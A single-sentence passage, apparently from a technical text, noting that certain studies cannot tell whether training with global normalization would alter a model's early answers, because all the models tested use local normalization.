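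These studies also cannot show whether training with global normalization would have changed a model's early answers, because all the models they tested normalize locally.
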